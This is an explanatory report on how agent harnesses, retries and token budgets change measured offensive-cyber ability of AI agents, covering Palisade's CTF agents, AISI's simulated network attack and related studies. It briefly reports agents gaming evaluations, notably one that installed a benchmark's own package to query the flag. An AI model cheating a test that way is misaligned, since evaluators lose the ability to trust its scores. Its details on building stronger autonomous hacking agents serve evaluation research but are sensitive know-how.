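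ReAct had a mixed record before this. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on database questions from 47.3% to 58.7% but lowered its score on Linux commands from 46.5% to 20.5%. The comparison was uneven, because the original loop ended automatically once the answer was right, while the ReAct agent had to decide when it had finished. Someone who had read only the Linux result might have left ReAct out of a hacking agent, but Palisade regarded it as the most important improvement.

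The final agent, ReAct&Plan, combines the two strategies. GPT-4o writes a thought and a command on each of up to 30 turns. Before turn 12, o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, assesses the situation and writes a plan. If the agent fails, it starts over, for up to five attempts in total. It solved 81 of the 85 exercises.

Palisade also tried Tree of Thoughts, an elaborate method, on the exercises that were still unsolved. At each step, this method proposes five possible commands, runs each in a fresh copy of the environment and continues from the two most promising results. It did not beat ReAct&Plan, and Palisade found that giving ReAct several attempts worked better.

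### What the harness added to GPT-4o

The rise from 40% to 95% is a mixed reversal because the models changed along with the harness. GPT-4 produced the first figure, while GPT-4o and o1-preview produced the second. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) later attributed the 40% to GPT-4o, which made it look as if the harness alone had caused the rise.

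Palisade's own data include a fairer comparison, with GPT-4o in both the old and new harnesses. When GPT-4o wrote the plans as well as the thoughts and commands, the new agent solved 79 exercises, or 93%. With the old harness, GPT-4o had solved only 43, despite having ten attempts instead of five. At most six exercises remained unsolved, so GPT-4o solved at least 36 of the 42 that it had previously failed ten times in a row. Petrov and Volkov say that this reversal took only five weeks of elicitation.

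No such comparison exists for DeepMind's 24 of 81. Palisade tested only OpenAI models, so its results don't show how much Gemini 1.0 would have improved in the new harness. DeepMind's test arguably left a great deal untried, but Palisade's results don't establish that Gemini 1.0 could have scored 95%.

To find out which parts of the new agent mattered, Palisade changed one setting at a time, a method called ablation.

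| Change to the full agent | Solved, out of 85 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 | 2 |
| No planning step | 78 | 3 |
| No extra tools installed | 78 | 3 |
| Each command has 10 seconds to finish, not 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 4 |
| Original command format instead of structured output | 73 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini writes the thoughts and commands | 71 | 10 |

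Using a smaller model caused the largest loss, and among changes to the harness, changing the command format did. The second result slightly undermines the test's original purpose, because whether the harness can parse a command has nothing to do with hacking, yet it decided at least as many exercises as any of the tools or plans did.

The other losses are small, between two and four exercises, and Palisade gave only one score for each setting. Its researchers had already noticed that an agent could solve an exercise once and fail it on the next try with identical settings. Without repeated runs of the same agent on the same exercises, a difference of two or three could be chance. The settings are also not fully independent. An agent that stops after ten turns never reaches the planning step at turn 12, so unless Palisade moved that step, the ten-turn agent had no plan.

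The harness as a whole may have mattered a lot even though each part mattered little. The separate losses from removing the planning step, the extra tools, the long time limit, the extra turns and the structured output add up to 21 exercises, but the final agent solved 38 more than GPT-4o did with ten attempts in the old harness. Some of the parts probably do the same job. For instance, an agent with 30 turns and five attempts has time to install a missing program or work around it, but with fewer turns and attempts, the lack of that program may make it fail.

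Palisade also didn't test some likely causes in its ablation. It didn't remove the written thoughts, shorten the history again or reduce the five attempts to one. Palisade judged that ReAct mattered most by comparing whole agent designs, which is reasonable evidence but doesn't measure the effect of the written thoughts alone.

### High-school puzzles and harder ones

Palisade concluded that language models had passed the high-school level in offensive security, which fits the benchmark. It also said its results contradicted earlier research suggesting that the leading models "cannot do cybersecurity". This second claim goes too far in the other direction, because most of what security specialists do is harder than a picoCTF exercise.

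*CTF-Dojo* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 87% of the InterCode exercises but only 18% of NYU CTF Bench, a university-level collection, in the same harness. The weakest model in that comparison, a small version of Qwen2.5-Coder, solved 34% of InterCode and 2% of NYU CTF Bench. A better harness had removed obstacles that were hiding what the models could do on easy puzzles, but the models still differed in ability and the puzzles in difficulty.

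### Whether the models remembered the flags

PicoCTF's exercises and many of their solutions are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Palisade began to suspect this when its scores far exceeded earlier ones, and when an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes got stuck on one exercise and submitted the flag from another.

The researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving the exercises and gave it 12 turns for each exercise. It submitted nine correct flags. Seven took only one or two turns, which Palisade read as a sign that the exercises were straightforward. Two of those seven flags came from the same exercise, which was listed twice.

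Even if all nine came from memory, and all nine are among the 81 successes, counting them as failures leaves 72 of 85, or 85%, still far above 47%. But the check can detect only flags that the model produces on request. A model may remember how to solve an exercise without remembering the flag, or recall a flag only after seeing a particular file. The model may therefore have seen some of the other 76 flags even though it didn't recite them.

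The agent's work on Task 16 increased the suspicion. It began with the material it had been given, then used a web address from Task 54 and found that task's flag. Palisade thought it likely that OpenAI's training data included part of the collection, which might also help explain why GPT models started higher than Gemini.

Memorisation explains the rise in GPT-4o's score less well than it explains the score itself. Anything GPT-4o had memorised was also available to it in the old harness, where it failed 42 exercises ten times each. The new harness might have made recall easier, for example by showing the model more of each file, but the effect would have to be very large to account for all 36 additional successes.

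*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) studied the problem on a different benchmark. Agents solved 14.4% of the older, public exercises in NYU CTF Bench but only 6.3% in five live contests, whose exercises had no published solutions yet. The contests may have been harder, so the gap does not measure how much the agents relied on memory. Instructing one agent to rely only on its own reasoning lowered its average score on the public exercises from 13.6% to 9.7%, but the instruction may also have discouraged legitimate use of its knowledge.

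An agent with a web search tool solved 24.1% of the public exercises, compared with 12.6% without it, but Lee and colleagues found 71 attempts at cheating in its logs. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package and queried it for the flag. Some of the increase in score was therefore not evidence of hacking skill.

### An agent that improved itself for under $36

Palisade's researchers improved their agent by studying its mistakes. Wei and colleagues, at Princeton and elsewhere, asked how far an attacker could get by using computing time instead. They ruled out human hints and help from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the model itself and the environment's response to the flags it submitted.

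They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model that anyone can download, and divided 90 InterCode exercises into 54 for development and 36 for the final test. The agent's average score @1 on the test exercises was initially 0.58. It improved by more than 40% with eight hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, at a cost of less than $36.

The 40% is a relative increase, from 0.58 to at least 0.81, or about eight more exercises out of 36. It also comes from comparing a single attempt with several, so an attacker who could not start again after each failure would get only part of the gain.

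Wei and colleagues estimated the value of extra attempts by running each exercise 12 times. If c of the 12 runs succeed, the estimated score @k for that exercise is

1 − C(12 − c, k) / C(12, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k runs that contain only failures. For an exercise with three successes in 12 runs, the estimated score @5 is 1 − 126/792, or about 0.84. They then averaged over the exercises.

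In the most effective method, the same model read the trajectory after each failed attempt and wrote a short note listing one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The harness added the note to the prompt for the next attempt. The eight hours allowed at most 15 of these rounds, compared with 33 ordinary attempts, but the 15 rounds did better. The formula above doesn't apply to this method because each attempt depends on the previous failures.

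An attacker who gets only one attempt has to improve the agent beforehand. Wei and colleagues trained the model on 33 of its own successful trajectories from the development exercises, and it then did better on the test exercises too. Longer training made the model more successful on a single attempt at the development exercises, but its attempts became more alike, so retrying helped less. In another experiment, the model repeatedly rewrote the agent's working procedure and kept the versions that scored well. This also raised the single-attempt success rate, though the results varied a lot from round to round.

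In *CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 486 successful trajectories from two other models, some produced with hints from published solutions to other exercises. Its score on InterCode-CTF rose from 65.9% to 83.5%, a gain of 16 exercises out of 91. Because training changes the model, this result does not overturn a finding about the original one, but outsiders can train any downloadable model this way after its developer has finished testing it.

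*Cyber-Zero* reports a more extreme case, in which a small model that other researchers had trained for software engineering scored zero on all three collections of hacking exercises. Zhuo and colleagues looked at its output and found that it was failing to follow basic instructions. After training on simulated hacking sessions, it solved 46.2% of the InterCode exercises. The model it was built from had scored 34.1% without any such training, so the zero did not mean that the small model lacked all knowledge of hacking.

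More sophisticated harnesses do not always beat repeated attempts. Nordio and Lotto (2026), in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks*, tested models small enough to run on an ordinary computer on a modified version of the benchmark. When a first attempt failed, their harness divided the work between two copies of the same model. One kept brief reports of what had been tried and chose the next strategy, and the other carried out that strategy, starting with an empty history.

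The new harness raised the larger model's score from 0.23 to 0.39, using about 8,700 tokens per exercise. Five plain attempts scored 0.41 but used 13,500 tokens, and three plain attempts, which used about as many tokens as the harness, scored 0.35. For the smaller model, the harness was less efficient than plain retries. It scored 0.19 with about 8,000 tokens, while two plain attempts scored 0.20 with 4,800. Without the plain attempts for comparison, a gain that came mostly from trying again would have looked like the effect of a better design.

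### Open contests

Palisade's 95% was one team's result, and Palisade had good reason to doubt that its own elicitation was the best available. In March 2025 it invited outside teams to enter agents in two live hacking contests. Petrov and Volkov call this crowdsourced elicitation, which means letting many teams compete to get the best performance from AI instead of relying on one evaluator's harness.

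Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, supplied 20 challenges for the first contest, called AI vs. Humans. The organisers chose cryptography and reverse engineering, which an agent could do on its own computer. They set the difficulty by running Palisade's ReAct&Plan agent on older challenges, aiming for AI to solve about half.

| Agent in AI vs. Humans | Solved, out of 20 | Rank among all teams |
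|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade's Claude Code | 19 | 21 |
| FCT | 19 | 30 |
| Imperturbable | 19 | 33 |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 |
| Palisade's ReAct&Plan | 14 | 66 |

Four of the seven agents solved 19 challenges. ReAct&Plan, which had solved almost all of InterCode-CTF three months earlier, came last among them. CAI placed 20th, in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams and the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved at least one challenge.

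Three agents each solved 19 of the 20 challenges, although the amount of work behind them varied widely. CAI's developers, from a security startup, had spent about 500 hours on their harness. Imperturbable's developer spent 17 hours adapting EnIGMA and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Much of that time went into prompts that stopped the model from guessing flags, made it inspect the files before choosing a strategy and recommended tools it could use more easily. Palisade's second entry was an unmodified Claude Code with a prompt about hacking contests. Because all three agents came so close to the maximum score, the results don't show whether CAI's 500 hours would have helped on harder challenges.

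The agents also used different models, so the table does not isolate the effect of the harness. It does show that the organisers' forecast was much too low, because they had estimated the ability of AI from their own agent and other people's agents were considerably better.

A week later, some of the same teams entered Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger contest with 62 challenges and 8,129 registered teams. CAI solved 20 and came 859th. Palisade's Claude Code solved five, an agent based on the programming tool Aider solved three, and ReAct&Plan solved two.

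Palisade had not designed its harnesses to communicate with external machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. This explains much of the collapse but not all of it, because Claude Code solved at most five of the roughly 20 challenges that needed no outside connection. Those local challenges may have been harder than the ones in the first contest, or the harness may have had other weaknesses.

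If Palisade had been the only team to enter an AI, the best AI score would have been 5 of 62, and a reader could have taken it as evidence that agents were still poor at varied, realistic challenges. CAI scored four times that. Petrov and Volkov also used the contest to estimate how long a task AI could handle. They found that AI could solve about half of the challenges that took a median participant around an hour, though this estimate also depends on who entered.

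Few outside teams took part. Palisade invited nine startups that specialise in offensive AI to the first contest, and none accepted. CAI's team contacted Palisade on its own initiative. Only two AI teams, including Palisade's, took part in Cyber Apocalypse.

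## Failures caused by stopping too early

Every harness described so far limited the length of each attempt. Naptime gave a model 16 steps, and Palisade's best agent had 30 turns. Other evaluators cap the tokens, hours or money an agent can use. A limit stops a stuck agent from running up costs indefinitely, and a shared limit makes models easier to compare. But an attempt that reaches the limit counts as a failure even if the agent was still making progress.

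A budget cap does little harm if agents either succeed early or not at all. This was roughly true of hacking tests for a long time, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute). Older models lost track of their work, recovered badly from errors and planned poorly over long stretches, so a larger budget mostly added cost. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, found that this had begun to change with models released in November 2025.

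### Why a cap affects the longest tasks first

Suppose an agent needs 500,000 tokens to solve a short exercise and 5 million to solve a long one. If each attempt is capped at 2.5 million tokens, the agent can solve the short exercise but will always fail the long one. Every retry stops at the same cap, so ten failures are no better evidence than one that the agent can't do the long exercise.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) shows how strongly the number of tokens an agent needs depends on the length of the task. For each task, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any tested agent had used to solve it. The tasks were 78 of AISI's own capture-the-flag exercises and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents. Tokens rose with human time as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a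 person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Because AISI counted only the successes that used the fewest tokens, the pattern probably reflects the work the tasks require and not only wasted effort.

AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. These rise too steeply to fit its own power law, which has an exponent of at most 1. A week has about 10,000 minutes, so the power law allows at most a 10,000-fold increase, but the figures rise about a million-fold. Individual tasks also vary a lot around the trend, which excludes tasks that no agent solved. Still, tasks that take people longer clearly tend to need more tokens, so a low token cap hides successes on long tasks.

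In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempted AISI's six tasks that would take an expert over eight hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, it always solved five of them but did not always solve the sixth. When AISI removed the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt.

### How an agent uses 50 million tokens

An evaluator can spend 50 million tokens on one long attempt or on ten attempts of 5 million each. Ten short attempts give the agent ten chances to start with the right idea, but none can finish a task that needs 20 million tokens. One long attempt lets the agent explore and fix its mistakes, though an agent that settles on a wrong theory early may spend the whole budget on it.

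The token total represents less distinct text than its size suggests, because in most of these tests it counts everything the model reads, and the harness resends the history with every call. With a history of 100,000 tokens, 500 calls use up 50 million tokens.

But the history keeps growing, and without compaction it would fill the context window long before the budget ran out. The AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used a simple form of compaction. Whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary that replaced the earlier turns. The agent can then keep working for as long as the budget lasts.

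### What larger budgets revealed in hacking tests

For the March 2026 study, AISI and Irregular each ran models from November 2025 and earlier on a subset of their private hacking tests. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both gave the agents a way to condense their history.

Success rates rose with the token budget for both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more and made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those usual in the field. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have listed those tasks as unsolved. That would be about six tasks in a suite of 71, the number McFadyen and colleagues give for AISI's collection.

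Each curve follows one model in one harness, so its rise comes from the budget, not a newer model. AISI could not say exactly how much the harness's design contributed, since an agent without compaction might have gained far less. It also had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely.

An agent's score partway through a long run may understate what it could do on a smaller budget. In a note on measures of ability, METR (2026) points out that people and agents may plan differently when they know how much time they have. An agent expecting 50 million tokens may explore slowly at first, so its score after 2 million could be lower than that of an agent told to finish within 2 million. METR doesn't know how large this effect is, and the effect cannot explain the late successes.

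### A simulated network attack that needed 30 million tokens

AISI's longest tests are cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a company network with about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and finally taking data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

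No model that AISI tested completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. Under a cap of 10 million, none would have completed it, and a reader might have concluded that AI could not yet carry out a full network attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each, and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. That average was still rising at the token limit. A later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. By August, a joint assessment by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) counted four publicly released closed models that had finished the range, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model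 developed for public download, had finished it in 1 of 10 attempts.

These successes needed a large token budget, but the first completion also depended on a better model. Claude Opus 4.6 had 100 million tokens in the April test too, but averaged 16 steps and never finished. Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off before it reached the limit, which McFadyen and colleagues attribute to a lack of ability.

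AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) notes that when an agent stopped making progress, it could mean either that the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or that it could not keep a long plan together. The range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing it shows only that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network.

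### Time horizons at two budgets

Evaluators often summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI, which uses 80% reliability, estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when given 2.5 million tokens per task. This means the model would succeed 80% of the time on similar hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

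AISI kept the cap at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, but acknowledged that this understated what the models could do. In July it also published estimates at 50 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times behind them.

| Estimate for AISI's hacking tasks | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
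|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon of one recent frontier model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| 80% horizon of the best models | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
| Time in which the best horizon doubles | 67 to 91 days | 40 to 50 days |

The doubling times cover models released in the year before July 2026. AISI describes the trend as about 60% steeper at the larger budget. This is because newer models gain more from extra tokens, so an evaluator who keeps the low cap underestimates the newest models the most. Quoted rates of progress in AI hacking therefore depend partly on the token budget the evaluator chose.

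The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. As of May, the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI said that month that without the cap, models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. The July estimate comes from a fitted curve with a statistical penalty on extreme values. When models solve nearly all the long tasks, the estimate depends partly on that penalty, and only longer tasks could settle the figure.

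### Why the line cannot continue forever

In the March tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to AISI's success rate. On a chart where every doubling takes up the same width, the results form a roughly straight line. AISI illustrates the consequence with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes log₂(25), or about 4.64, doublings, so the gain is

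(30 − 5) / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 percentage points per doubling.

Each additional point takes steadily more tokens. The first 5.4 points took 2 million extra tokens, but going from 50 million to 100 million brings the model only to about 35%.

The line can describe only the range of budgets that somebody has tested. It has to bend somewhere, because extending it far enough in either direction gives impossible success rates. It would reach 100% after another 13 doublings, at about 410 billion tokens per attempt, and one more doubling would take it over 105%. In the other direction, it reaches zero at about 1 million tokens and is negative below that.

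The average score rises smoothly because the model can solve a few more tasks with each larger budget. The rise ends when the only tasks left are ones the model could not solve at any budget. That point depends on the tasks, and an evaluator cannot predict it from the earlier part of the line.

Agents can also become less productive during long attempts. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four general-purpose agents on 14 open-ended problems, such as making programs run faster, with up to 100 million tokens per session. They compared each agent's progress with what it would gain from making independent fresh starts and keeping the best result. Early in a session, several agents improved faster than fresh starts would have. After the first few compactions, they improved no faster than fresh starts.

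On one packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues used the point where this happened to divide 100 million tokens among three sessions. The result beat a single long session by 264 points on Elo, a rating scale based on pairwise comparisons, and ten short sessions by 355. Under the Elo formula, those gaps mean winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. This was one puzzle, but it suggests that when a long attempt stops improving, the model may not have reached its limit and the agent may do better to start again.

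### Tasks that gain little from a larger budget

Most of the evidence so far comes from hacking, where an agent can try an exploit and see at once whether it worked. McFadyen and colleagues looked for the same effect elsewhere. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, up to 30 million tokens per attempt in the same plain harness. The agents could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the runs the harness reported each answer's score, and in the other half it only confirmed receipt. Each model made five attempts per task in each condition.

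| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Gain beyond usual budget, points | One long run | Ten short runs, same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
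| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small because their usual budgets are already large. AISI reports a rise of about 25% on software tasks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The gain on FrontierMath is larger but uncertain, since the test had only 12 problems and each is worth more than eight points.

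On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models' performance levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and hundreds of times more tokens barely improved it. The agents had no tools on this benchmark, so they could not run a program to check whether their medical advice was good. AISI concludes that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

Yet the best of ten fresh attempts scored far higher on HealthBench than one long attempt, so the models could give better answers than a single run produced. Some of that gain may come from grading errors, since the highest of ten noisy scores is likely to be too high. The grader was another language model, and its scores differed considerably from those of stronger graders.

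Unsuccessful attempts rarely ended because they reached the token cap. When agents received no feedback, at most 8% of runs on four of the five benchmarks used up their tokens, compared with about a third on TerminalBench. The harness stopped the other runs because the agent had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. A larger token budget alone would not have changed those results. But the repetition rule is also a stopping rule, and McFadyen and colleagues describe a plateau as a property of their set-up, not proof that the models could not improve further.

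More computation doesn't always help with security work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that scores on capture-the-flag exercises rose with more computation, but that success at investigating alerts for a company's defenders depended more on disciplined use of tools and records. AISI also notes that METR's results suggest a limit to the gains from more computation on some software engineering tasks.

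Evidence is mixed on whether newer models gain more from each extra token. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models nearly always gained more from each tenfold increase in budget on hacking exercises, but they found almost no such relationship on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (August 2026) reports that the largest useful budget has grown over time but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. A budget that was ample for last year's models may therefore be too small for this year's, even on tasks where the newer models gain no more from each token.

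### Cost per success as a guide to when to stop

Long attempts cost less than their token counts suggest. In the March study, an attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's attempts averaged from under $1 on easy challenges to about $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. On "The Last Ones", AISI put the price of 100 million tokens at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

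Repetition makes evaluations expensive. Five attempts at each of 71 exercises, at $10 each, cost $3,550 for one model, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* (August 2026) says that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI addresses this with a program that stops repeating a task once the estimated success rate is precise enough. In trials it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without cutting any single attempt short. The program requires more data when the success rate is below 1%, because one rare success may be what the test was meant to find.

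Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes using cost per success to decide how long each attempt should last. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In one example, a leading model solved a challenge involving misused encryption in 1.7% of attempts. An attempt cost $3.81 on average, so a success cost $3.81 / 0.017, or about $224. Many criminals could afford that, even though the success rate sounds negligible.

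On another challenge, which involved spreading through a network using a known flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16% of attempts. Attempts cost $40.18 on average, or about $965 per success. The successful ones cost only $7.15 on average because they ended as soon as the agent reached its goal, while many failures ran to the 1,000-turn limit. If every success had cost less than $10, stopping all attempts at $10 would have cut the cost per success to $240 or less.

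Cost per success is generally high when the token cap is so low that almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the cap rises, then climbs again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. AISI and Irregular found this pattern in their data and recommend using the lowest point to choose a budget. An attacker could sensibly stop there too, unless a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

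An evaluator who wants to show that a model cannot do a task has to keep testing past the dip, because the rarest successes come after it. If no attempt succeeds, the cost per success is undefined, and evaluators can report only how much they spent. Irregular observes that a task still unsolved after $10,000 of tokens is very different from one that the testers abandoned after $2.

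## Telling a gain from the harness apart from a gain in the model

The first completion of AISI's simulated network attack needed both a larger token budget and a better model. Likewise, in many of the best-known reversals, both the model and the harness changed between one team's reported failure and another team's later success. The older model may have had the ability but been held back by its harness, or it may have lacked the ability, in which case the original finding was correct but is now out of date.

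If the same model fails a test and later passes it with a new harness, the gain did not come from a better model. Naptime used a model that Meta had already tested, so the ability existed when Meta reported the failure. The distinction matters to a company that released a model because the model had failed a test. If a new harness alone reverses the result, the company released the ability along with the model, which may not be true if the reversal also needed a newer model.

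### The two-by-two comparison

To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs four scores, one for each combination of model (old or new) and harness (old or new). The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented success rates | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 15% | 45% |
| New model | 25% | 75% |

Someone who follows only the headlines sees 15% and then 75%, a rise of 60 points. The new harness adds 30 points to the old model, and the new model adds 10 points in the old harness. That leaves 20 points, called the interaction, which appear only when the new model runs in the new harness:

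75 − 45 − 25 + 15 = 20

So the harness's share of the 60 points depends on the order of the changes. The harness adds 30 points if it changes first and 50 if it changes after the model.

It is simpler to tell whether the old model had hidden ability, because only one cell matters, the old model in the new harness. The old model scored 45% there, so it could clearly do much more than its first test showed. If it had scored 15% there too, the old finding would have held in this harness, and the whole improvement would have depended on the new model.

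In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues recommend at least a two-by-two comparison and divide the variance of the scores into three parts:

total variance = variance between models + variance between harnesses + interaction

In the invented table, the two models average 30 and 50, and the two harnesses average 20 and 60, so the overall average is 40. Each model's average is 10 points from the overall average, a variance of 10² = 100. Each harness's average is 20 points from it, a variance of 20² = 400. The total variance of the four scores is 525, so the interaction between model and harness accounts for the remaining 25. By this measure, the harness accounts for 76% of the variance, the model for 19% and the interaction for 5%.

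The interaction accounted for a third of the 60-point gain but only a twentieth of the variance. Variance shares show which factor matters more across a set of agents, but they are a poor guide to what one old model could have done.

They also depend on which models are compared. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on programming tasks and found that the harness caused 7.8 times as much variance as the model. They had chosen models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard, and they limit their claim to models of comparable ability. The models in a reversal were often released a year or more apart, so the model's share of the variance could be much larger.

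The four scores are comparable only if the tasks, scoring and stopping rules stay the same. They also need repeated runs, because the interaction combines the errors of all four. On 100 tasks with a success rate near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 5 points. If the errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of about 10 points, so the 20-point interaction in the example would be only moderately strong evidence.

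### RAND's retest

The research organisation RAND first studied whether chatbots help people hack. Novices and more technical users worked on capture-the-flag challenges for up to eight hours, with leading models from August 2025 as chatbots. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved all of them, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human supervisors did little beyond dealing with hung programs.

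| | Person with a chatbot | Claude Code, lightly supervised |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 models | Harder challenges almost never solved | Not reported |
| 4.6-generation models | Not reported | All challenges solved |

Half the table is missing, so no one can tell whether the 2025 models already had the ability (the top right cell) or whether people would now succeed with a better chatbot alone (the bottom left cell).

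The change of harness was also unusually large. In the first study, a person had to understand the chatbot's advice, decide whether to follow it and carry out the work. Claude Code runs commands and reads the results itself, so the retest removed the participants' mistakes as well as the chatbot's limits.

The missing experiment with 2025 models was possible at the time. Claude Code had already done well in Palisade's first hacking contest in March 2025. That contest used different challenges, so its result can't replace the missing one, but it does make a near-zero score in the missing experiment less likely.

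Sperisen and colleagues conclude that non-experts can now carry out attacks that they could not in 2025. The retest supports the claim about the present, whether the gain came from the model or the harness. The claim about 2025 is less well supported, because the first study shows only what people could not do with chatbots. A non-expert who had installed an agent that year might have done better.

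The cost and time figures are also harder to interpret because not every attempt started from scratch. In at least one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the target system. RAND treats this as a warning about partly repaired systems.

### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100%

More of the cells are known for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize launched in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need, so it is not a simple success rate. Leading models scored under 1% that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

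ARC Prize studied 160 replays and reasoning records to find out why, and traced the cause to the models' thinking. The models identified what a single action did but failed to turn it into a general rule. They mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris. When they completed a level, they often learned nothing that helped with the next.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gave a different explanation for the low score of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

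OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The model was the same in both runs, so the gain came from the harness. The result also casts some doubt on ARC Prize's earlier diagnosis, because a model that loses its plans after every move will struggle to carry a lesson from one level to the next. But OpenAI did not report rerunning GPT-5.5, so it is unknown how much of that model's low score of 0.43% was due to the harness.

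A harness could also raise scores by supplying part of the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as the settings and cost are reported, and OpenAI's two settings meet that condition.

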